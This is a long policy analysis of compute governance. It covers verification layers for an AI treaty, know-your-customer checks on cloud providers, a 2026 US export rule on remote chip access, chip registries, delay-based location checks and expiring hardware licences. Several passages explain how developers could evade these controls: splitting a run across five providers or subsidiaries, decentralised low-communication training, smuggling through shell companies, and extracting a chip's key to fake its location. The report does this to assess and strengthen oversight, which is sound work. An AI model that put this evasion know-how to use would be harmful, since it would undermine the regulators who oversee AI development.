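Several of Rahman's recommendations build on a working paper by Baker and colleagues, researchers at RAND and other organisations who interviewed 18 experts. The researchers asked how countries that distrust one another could check compliance with AI rules without exposing trade secrets. In their framework, inspectors have to confirm both that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared work, either in known data centres or on hidden chips, including large decentralised collections of them.

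The report proposes six layers of checks. If fully developed, each could verify compliance by itself, so a failure in one layer would not make the whole system fail.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides trust intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
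| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, and inspectors rerun parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and inspectors need trusted computers of their own |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie successfully |
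| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to verify |

Network taps and sensors work only where somebody has installed them, so they can't find a hidden site. They can still make distributed runs harder by ensuring that companies don't secretly use chips in their declared data centres for them. Features built into chips could eventually help with hidden sites, but most existing chips lack these features. For now, finding undeclared chips depends mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Governments could introduce these three layers soonest, but Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

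The six layers would not be enough to enforce the treaty's lowest limits. Baker and colleagues designed them for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, $31 million buys about a thousand chips and $1.6 million about 50, before the cost of other equipment. Extending the checks to clusters of 16 would put small companies and university departments under the same surveillance as the largest laboratories. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power, and they propose limiting it to large-scale computing as one safeguard.

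## Rented computing power: customer checks and the 2026 US rule on remote access

Many AI companies rent chips in cloud providers' data centres instead of buying their own. The provider knows who opened each account, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, so several proposals would rely on it to check customers. The United States has partly adopted this approach. Since 19 November 2026, its export rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

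### What a provider can see

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud providers check their customers, much as banks check people who open accounts. Their scheme has four parts:

- a compute threshold that changes over time, so that it catches developers of high-risk models and spares others
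- clear rules on which records providers keep and which high-risk customers they report
- enough government staff and expertise to run and enforce the scheme
- cooperation with other countries, so that it keeps working

They argue that this would allow more precise control than other proposals. For example, a provider can cut off a single customer, while an export ban affects every buyer in a country.

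Providers would not have to read anyone's code or data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes what cloud companies already record.

| Information | Whether providers have it |
|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes |
| Number and type of chips, rental period | Yes, because they need it to reserve the machines |
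| Data traffic and energy use | Yes, for monitoring their equipment |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do |
| Code, training data and model settings | No, because collecting them would violate customers' privacy |

The number of chips and the rental period are enough to estimate a customer's compute. A thousand H100s running for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% of their rated speed perform

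1,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

It is harder to tell what the customer is doing. Seferis and Fist suggest setting limits for a job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as "potentially training". Slow links therefore don't exempt a large job, although they did under the 2023 US definition of a cluster.

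The test is designed to flag too much rather than too little, so it would also catch weather simulations and heavily used chatbots. It could not distinguish running a chatbot from generating attempts for reinforcement learning, so an authority would have to ask the customer which it was doing.

### The 2024 draft on foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and to make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

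President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks rest on a separate order about cyberattacks, which Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still complete that part. Until it does, no one has to follow the draft. Seferis and Fist assume that providers already have to verify their customers' identity. In the United States, verification still depends largely on what each company collects for billing and security.

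In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that makes customer checks a condition of licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. Applicants must show that the recipient will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. They must also list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

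### One order split between five providers

Developers can defeat customer checks by splitting a training run among several providers, known as compute structuring, because each provider sees only its own part. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and splits the run equally among five providers. At 40% of rated speed, the whole run takes about 7 million H100-hours, or 2,900 chips for 100 days. Each provider rents out fewer than 600 chips and supplies 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

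Whether an authority notices depends on what providers report and how the authority adds up their reports. A beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately controls a customer.

| Rule | What the authority receives | Does it see 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Providers report any customer that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP with them | Nothing, because each share is a fifth of the limit | No |
| Providers report customers above 10²³ FLOP, and the authority adds up by customer | Five reports under one name | Yes |
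| The same, but five subsidiaries place the orders | Five reports under five names | No |
| The same five subsidiaries, but the authority adds up by beneficial owner | Five reports that lead to one owner | Yes |

Lowering the limit for each provider would help less than setting a shared limit. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per provider would catch these five orders but not twenty orders of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A shared limit would work for any number of providers, as long as each share is large enough to report. A reporting floor of 10²³ FLOP is a hundredth of that limit, the same ratio Seferis and Fist suggest for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

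A low floor means more reports about harmless customers. A hundred H100s running for a month perform about 10²³ FLOP, which means that many start-ups and university departments would cross the floor. Providers could generate the reports automatically from billing records, but the authority would still have to avoid treating every reported customer as a suspect.

The floor also has to apply to everything a customer rents over a long period, not to each job separately. Seferis and Fist add up both consecutive and simultaneous jobs. They assume a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They consider the scheme effective if it forces a secret run to take three years or more, because better models will have overtaken the result by then.

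One weakness of Seferis and Fist's method is that it counts simultaneous jobs together only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. Seferis and Fist argue that a thousandfold reduction in traffic would still leave a visible and regular pattern, but they relied on experiments with models of at most a billion parameters. They acknowledge that the method would fail if separate jobs could train one model with almost no communication.

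Covenant-72B came closer to that point. Its participants cut the data they sent by a factor of more than 4,000, to an average of about 13 megabits per second each. Many ordinary customers send that much, for example when they stream video or copy backups, so a limit low enough to catch this traffic would also flag many of them.

Counting all the potential training that one owner pays for, regardless of traffic, would be safer. This would sometimes combine unrelated projects, such as a company's many small experiments, but the customer could explain that they are separate. The total for a developer that rents openly from several clouds would then be about as easy to see as if it had used only one.

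### What banks do about split deposits

Anti-money-laundering law already deals with customers who split their transactions to stay below a limit. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury's financial crime office, and they count several transactions by or for the same person on one day as one. Because all banks report to the same office, investigators can connect deposits at different banks. Banks also report suspicious patterns of smaller transactions, and the law protects them from lawsuits when they share information about suspected laundering with one another.

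A cloud scheme could copy most of this, but with a counting period of a year or more, because training takes months. It would also need a rule against deliberate splitting. In the United States, splitting a deposit to avoid a report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. A customer can have innocent reasons for renting from five cloud companies, such as price or a shortage of chips, so a similar offence would have to depend on intent. Prosecutors would probably need messages or witnesses to prove that intent.

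Banking practice also shows how ownership tests can fail. Banks usually identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, but if five partners each own 20%, this test misses all of them. Banks therefore also record someone who manages the company. Under a compute scheme, providers could similarly ask who directs the training and who will receive the finished model.

The number of reports should be less of a problem than in banking, where investigators receive millions a year. The world's stock of 15.7 million H100-equivalents could supply at most 157,000 customers with 100 chips each at any one time. The real number would be far lower because the largest companies use most of the chips.

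### Privacy, trade secrets and missing providers

Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report customers under a code instead of a name. Customers' usage can be totalled correctly across providers only if every provider uses the same code for the same owner, so somebody has to verify ownership and keep the key to the codes. Codes would hide a university department's identity reasonably well but would do little for the largest customers, because so few companies rent chips on that scale that the size of the order would identify them.

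The reports would also contain trade secrets, such as a laboratory's total compute and the date a large run began. Seferis and Fist would allow providers to exchange this information directly. This could reveal rivals' plans to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which rent out chips while also developing AI or investing in companies that do. Having a public body collect the reports instead would avoid this problem, but the body would become a target for spies. It could limit the damage from a leak by storing only the customer's code, the provider, the chip type, the hours and the dates.

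The scheme would also need many members. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracks 209 companies that rent out AI chips, 84 of which cover 95% of the market by volume. Both counts may be right, since few companies can host an entire frontier run. But a fifth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs fewer than 600 H100s, which far more than ten companies could supply.

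Many providers are abroad, where the US government cannot simply order them to check their customers. Customer checks also miss companies that train in their own data centres, because these companies have no provider to check them.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS has used its control over chip exports to regulate foreign data centres. In 2009 and 2014, it had said that export rules do not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company train a model on chips that nobody could ship to that company without a licence.

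BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, as BIS (2026) announced. It requires a licence when three conditions hold:

- Someone exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips or related equipment, anywhere in the world.
- That person has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to serve certain customers, directly or indirectly. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
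- The data centre provides these customers with a "significant volume" of computing power.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate TPP, engineers multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the threshold corresponds to

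12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

Using 8-bit numbers gives the same answer, because the chip is twice as fast with numbers half as long. This avoids the ambiguity in Biden's 2023 order, whose cluster threshold was also more than 130 times as high. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. They would need almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer could stay below the TPP threshold and still complete a fairly large run, because the threshold measures capacity and not how long it is used.

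Who needs the licence depends on when the data centre starts serving such a customer.

| Situation | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| New chips are going to a data centre that will serve the customer | Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips |
| A data centre starts serving the customer after receiving its chips | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer |
| A data centre already served the customer before the rule appeared | The data centre, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027), if it wants to continue |

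A data centre that misses the 90-day deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. In May, BIS (2026) had told operators acting in good faith that its guidance at the time did not require them to stop using chips they already had. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding questions. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers carefully, including whether they have indirect Chinese owners. This amounts to a know-your-customer duty, though a much narrower one than Egan and Heim proposed. It concerns customers from particular countries and doesn't require a report whenever someone trains a large model.

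Commercial recommender systems, which choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, do not need a licence. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is doing, because the same chips could also train a language model. Records of how busy the chips are might not show which of these the customer is doing, so the operator may need contractual promises from the customer and a right to check them.

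### How the rule adds up capacity

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if a network lets them pool resources, spread jobs and copy data "as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough, and the definition as described sets no minimum link speed or maximum distance. This makes it better suited to low-communication training than the 2023 definition of a cluster.

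Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,200 H100s outside China, 300 at each of four data centres. The chips at each site have a combined TPP of 4.75 million, and the total across all four sites is 19 million.

| Arrangement | TPP that counts | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One provider runs the four sites as a single network | 19 million | Yes |
| Four unrelated providers each host a separate project | 4.75 million at each site | No |
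| Four unrelated providers each host part of one low-communication run | Unclear | Unclear |

In the last arrangement, only the customer's software connects the sites. BIS could argue that the sites share a workload, but four competing companies unaware of one another's involvement hardly form a unified whole. Each might also lack "knowledge" of what the others supplied. BIS could close this gap by counting everything that a customer and its ultimate parent rent, from any provider. It would then have to collect reports from the providers, because none of them could see the total. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up capacity key issues for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

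The rule covers subsidiaries, so a Singapore company with a Chinese parent counts as a Chinese customer, whatever name is on the account. It is less clear whether the rule adds together rentals by unrelated Chinese customers, since BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If it does, ten start-ups renting 80 H100s each from the same data centre would exceed the threshold.

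A separate measure would extend controls on blacklisted organisations to affiliated companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays it until 10 January 2027.

### What Chinese companies can still rent

Chinese companies can still rent advanced chips abroad if BIS grants a licence or they stay below the threshold. But renting in small amounts would be a poor substitute for one large contract. To assemble 20,000 H100s while staying within the threshold at each site, a company would need at least 27 unlinked data centres. Under Epoch AI's naive rule, training across 27 nodes takes almost twice as much compute as training at one site. The company would also have to pass customer checks at all 27, and any operator who became suspicious could alert BIS.

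*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has set its own condition for foreign cloud providers, which must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A seller can check this figure in a company's accounts, but it is a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese customers receive. A provider with 50,000 chips could rent 20,000 of them to Chinese laboratories and still comply, while a provider with 500 chips and mostly Chinese customers would fail, even though it is below the BIS threshold.

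Both measures work only while data centres want chips that the US government or Nvidia can withhold. A provider that used Chinese-made chips would have less to lose, but it would have to find enough of them.

### Marketplaces for idle chips

Some websites let the owners of idle chips rent them out to strangers. Whether such a marketplace should count as a cloud provider depends on its role. If it assigns the jobs and takes the payments, it knows who the customer is and how many chip-hours they use, so it can run the same checks as a cloud company. If it only publishes offers, it may know neither. A law could define a provider as anyone who sells and controls access to computing power, whether or not they own the chips. The marketplace would then add up each customer's purchases from all its sellers, and an owner renting out four spare chips would have no extra paperwork.

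The November rule fits these marketplaces poorly. It places duties on those who export or transfer chips and those who own or operate data centres, and a marketplace may do none of these things. BIS might be able to treat the sellers' machines as linked data centres if the marketplace manages them as one system. Even then, an individual seller would rarely know how much a customer was renting elsewhere.

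In Bittensor's training runs, the network pays participants to supply computing power, and nobody rents the whole system. Some participants rent their machines from a cloud company, which can identify them, but each participant's share is small. A participant who stayed for all of Covenant-72B's training would have contributed about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of the 10²³ FLOP reporting floor. Adding up computing power by beneficial owner would not help either, because the participants are independent of one another.

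The authority would instead have to add up computing power by training run. Providers could ask customers which shared project they were contributing to, and members of a public project might answer honestly, since they have little reason to hide. The total would still leave out participants who own their machines, because they have no cloud account to check. A company that rents in five places leaves contracts and payments in each that lead back to the same owner. But when volunteers use their own hardware, an authority can learn about it only from the volunteers, the project's organisers or records of who bought the chips.

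## Export controls, chip registries and location checks

Rules about chips depend less on where training happens than rules about clusters, links or cloud accounts do. Spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the computation it needs, and usually increases it. By Rahman's figures, a distributed run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training would need about 2.7 times as many chips as the ordinary run to finish in the same time.

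A government can use export controls to limit who buys chips, keep a register of chip owners, check where the chips are, or require chips that stop working without a valid licence. So far, only export controls operate on a large scale.

### Export controls and smuggling

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant because a country with more chips keeps its advantage whatever training method its developers use. This argument holds only if the controls actually limit how many chips the targeted country obtains and its developers can't make up the difference with older or domestically made chips.

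Smugglers have moved enough chips to put that limit in doubt. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling, with totals of tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

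Smugglers usually buy chips through a shell company in a country without controls and ship them on from there. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced other routes through universities and Southeast Asian transit ports.

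If each of the 450,000 chips matched an H100 and ran at 40% of its rated speed, they would perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about three times the largest training run known at the end of 2025. But smuggled chips arrive in separate lots and probably belong to many buyers. Low-communication training makes these scattered lots more useful. By Epoch AI's naive rule, 64 owners who pooled the chips in equal shares could do the work of about 200,000 chips at one site. Without low-communication training, each owner could train only on their own share.

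The smuggled chips are only about 3% of the world's stock of 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Ansari cites Haydn Belfield's assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful" and that smuggling is relatively small. This fairly describes the world market, but 3% of the world's chips is enough to train a leading model.

Chinese developers have also found it hard to do without American-designed chips. By 2025, CNAS counted 22 notable models developed exclusively in China, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. The United States has since loosened its controls by allowing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power for now but have not slowed China's effort to replace American chips.

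### Older and mixed chips

A developer short of new chips can add older ones, since methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can mix chip generations in one training run. Rahman warns that a developer could therefore supplement registered chips with older, unregistered ones and cross a compute threshold without the regulator's knowledge.

Old chips are a costly substitute. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a third of an H100's speed. Replacing 10,000 H100s would take about 32,000 A100s and roughly 80% more electricity, plus the space and staff to run them. Older chips also make up a smaller share of the total each year as factories produce faster ones.

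### What a registry would record

A chip registry would track each AI chip from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Rahman traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald. A full registry would contain roughly these entries.

| Stage | What goes on record | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and type | Chip maker |
| First sale or export | Buyer and destination | Seller or exporter |
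| Installation | Owner and address | Owner or data centre |
| Resale or move | New owner or address | Both parties |
| Disposal | Evidence of destruction | Owner, with inspectors checking |

A chip registry is much more reliable if it starts with factory records, because one that starts with owners contains only the chips they choose to declare. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so a few companies could supply a complete list of new chips. Any chip on that list without a recorded current owner could then be identified as missing.

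CNAS (2025) proposes a smaller version that needs no new law. BIS could use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports a controlled chip, re-exports it or transfers its ownership. This would help trace smuggled chips, but would leave out most chips that stay in the United States.

A registry has to be more complete to reveal smaller training runs. Rahman estimated that a secret run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $31 million, and one equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion. At about $31,000 per H100, those sums would buy at most 1,000 and about 120,000 chips, respectively. The next table shows how many such runs the world's unregistered chips could support at once.

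| Share of chips registered | Unregistered H100-equivalents | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,570,000 | 1,570 | 13 |
| 99% | 157,000 | 157 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 15,700 | 15 | 0 |
| 99.99% | 1,570 | 1 | 0 |

A registry would have to cover more than 99% of chips to rule out the larger run by counting alone, and more than 99.99% to rule out the smaller one. No government is likely to achieve 99.99% coverage. A less complete registry would still help, because unregistered chips belong to thousands of owners and a developer would have to find and buy them without attracting attention.

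The largest gap in a new chip registry would be the chips already in use. If the registry covered only new chips and the world's stock doubled every year, older chips would make up half of the stock after one year and 3% after five, and would take almost seven years to fall below 1%. Registering existing data centres first would shorten this time considerably, because the largest companies own most of the chips.

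A registry works well for a company's distributed run because it lists all the chips under one owner, so nobody has to decide which sites form a cluster. For a decentralised run, it shows who owns each machine but not which machines are training the same model. The roughly 160 chips behind Covenant-72B would have appeared as small, unrelated holdings. If an authority learned about such a project in another way, it could at least use the registry to find out whom to ask.

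### How a location check works

A registry entry records only a chip's reported location. Delay-based location verification checks that location by measuring how quickly the chip responds to a message.

1. The operator of the system places landmark servers at known locations. According to Ansari, a few dozen would be enough for the whole world.
2. A landmark sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
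3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
4. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time from question to answer.
5. It converts the time into the greatest possible distance.
6. Other landmarks repeat the test, and the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

The greatest possible distance is

d = v × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 km per second in fibre. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds,

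d = 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. A response within 10 milliseconds is consistent with Kuala Lumpur, but also with Jakarta. It rules out Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, because a response from there through fibre would take about 20 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious authority would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 km away, which still excludes Hainan.

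A chip is usually closer than the distance calculated from its response time, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment takes time to respond. An owner can delay an answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean only that the network was busy.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), prefers this method to GPS, which is more precise but easier to fake. According to Ansari, the same work estimated that software for existing chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, is less optimistic and describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

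CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, except near a border. But a circle of that radius covers about twice the area of Greater London, so the method can't distinguish 960 chips in one building from 60 sites with 16 chips each in the same city. Regulators therefore could not use it to enforce a cluster threshold like the one in the proposed treaty.

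Rahman expects location checks to let an authority track down the sites of a secret run. At this accuracy, they would only narrow the search, and inspectors would still have to find the sites. Rahman argues more convincingly that the authority would notice if many chips stopped responding at once. CSET also recommends combining the checks with a few inspections.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes where a chip is from who uses it and for what purpose. A location check that places a chip in Kuala Lumpur doesn't show its user or purpose. It could be idle, processing queries from a bank's customers, or training a model for a company in China that accesses the chip remotely.

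### Licences that expire

A stronger tool would require a chip to get regular permission to operate. Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a version called offline licensing, in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. A thousand smuggled H100s with expired licences would then provide about as much computing power as ten licensed ones. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a service that lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already own.

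In a more detailed design by the researcher James Petrie, the chip generates a random number and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number. The chip checks the signature with a key built into its circuits, then adds an allowance of operations that runs down as the chip works. Because each licence matches one random number, the owner can't reuse an old one. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip begins to make errors and becomes useless.

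Petrie would spread about 10,000 copies of this lock across each chip so that an attacker would have to disable more than one. At 40,000 transistors each, the copies would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks each lock would need more than 40,000 to protect against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

Licences would work as well on scattered chips as on chips in one place, because each chip enforces its own licence. The authority would also learn from renewals how many chips each owner has in use. But it would need another source of information to decide which owners to refuse, and a technical failure in the licensing system could stop chips in hospitals and banks as well as those training a forbidden model.

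### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Some appear at more than one level because a basic version is much easier to build than a secure one.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Export controls, physical inspections, cloud billing records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data |
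| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry, location checks in software, know-your-customer checks |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant location checks, on-chip counting of operations, expiring licences enforced by hardware, proof of what a chip computed |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Link limits built into chips, training runs that several governments must approve with cryptographic keys |

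Ansari drew the ratings from published work and used the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. The ratings describe technical readiness and leave out most of the politics. Ansari rates remote shutdown of chips as needing research technically but speculative politically, since few countries would accept a foreign power being able to switch off their computers.

Ansari concludes that a treaty would depend most on the least mature tools. A domestic authority is better placed because it can order companies to hand over records and let inspectors in.

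### Tracking in December 2026

Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses servers' status reports and communication delays to assess whether chips are in an authorised place (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). A new head of compliance will report to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026).

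Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which is under 1% of the world's stock if each is about as fast as an H100. Even so, this coverage suggests that simple location checks have moved past Ansari's "near-term" level. The requirement does not apply to American cloud companies or to buyers who keep chips for themselves, and Voltgrid News found no start date for it. A smuggler would not install the software, so the useful signal is a chip that Nvidia sold to a neocloud but that never reports.

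The main bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House committee's version, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

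Under the bill, Commerce would choose the mechanism. The options include inspections, company statements and location checks by signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The result could therefore range from signed forms to a worldwide network of landmark servers. Shao's (2026) legal analysis criticises the bill's ambiguous wording and lack of enforcement provisions. The bill covers only chips that are abroad, so it would provide no information about a secret training run inside the United States.

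In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill and worked on its technical details with Nvidia, said the company's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. MIT Technology Review first reported Foster's account, which Nvidia did not confirm to the magazine. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable.

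Supporters have been trying to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill since at least July, when Beijing protested against the plan (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire (2026), *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Shepardson and Freifeld report that the text released on 8 December requires businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it within days.

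The other two chip measures in that text would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the legislation would also ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Such a ban would affect the number of chips in China more than any tracking system would, at least while it lasted.

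Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report from that year that US authorities had hidden ordinary tracking devices in selected chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert. These devices can expose a smuggling route, but they can't show where a chip goes once someone unpacks it. A 2025 BIS rule made it easier for certain foreign data centres to receive chips if they could prove that the chips had stayed in the approved country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that the rule named delay-based checks as one way to prove this. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the wider rule that this was part of.

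CSET recommends a trial period in which companies use whichever method they prefer, after which BIS could require the best one. It also recommends that one body remain responsible for each chip however often it changes hands, and that an independent organisation run the landmark servers. Nvidia's programme lacks that independence, because the company checks its own customers.

### Chips that the rules would miss

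Governments could not easily register every gaming computer. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 graphics card for home users, has 24 gigabytes of memory and performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a sixth of an H100's speed. Matching 1,000 H100s would take 6,000 of these cards, and storing Covenant-72B's weights alone would take seven. Leaving the cards out of a registry would create a real gap for small models and for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, but a much smaller one for training large models from scratch.

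Chips from Chinese factories are a more serious gap, because no US rule can require them to have a serial number or a location check. Ansari cites one assessment that these factories are generations behind in important equipment, but another that their best chips are close to recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a mathematical model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own chip development and very loose ones encourage smuggling.

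If China succeeds, other countries could also buy chips outside the American system. On-chip controls would take years to develop and several more to spread, so by the time they are ready, governments might no longer have the power to require them.

### Privacy and security flaws

Location data could reveal where a company is building data centres and how quickly. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, answers that the data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. This would protect customers from routine government surveillance but not from surveillance by the chip designer, which may compete with them because its customers sometimes develop their own chips. A full registry would raise greater concerns because a government would hold it, and Ansari notes that corrupt or oppressive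 officials could misuse it.

The mechanisms can also have flaws. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act would create a new target for hackers, and that passing it through the defence bill has left little room for debate. How serious a flaw would be depends on what the mechanism can do. An attacker who breaks a location check can lie about where a chip is or learn where others are, but one who breaks a remote off-switch could disable thousands of chips.

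A location check relies on the secret key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, which would let another machine answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences that are hard to copy. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

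Physical attacks on chips become expensive at scale. Ansari considers it implausible that even a government would open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and sees more danger in someone secretly changing the design before manufacture. A training run large enough to matter needs at least hundreds of chips, so a mechanism that can be broken is still useful if breaking it takes skilled work on each chip and leaves damage that inspectors can see.

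### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the idea of governing AI through compute. In Ansari's summary, Mueller argues that AI is "just distributed computing", so this approach would require total control over the world's networks and computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and thinks large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

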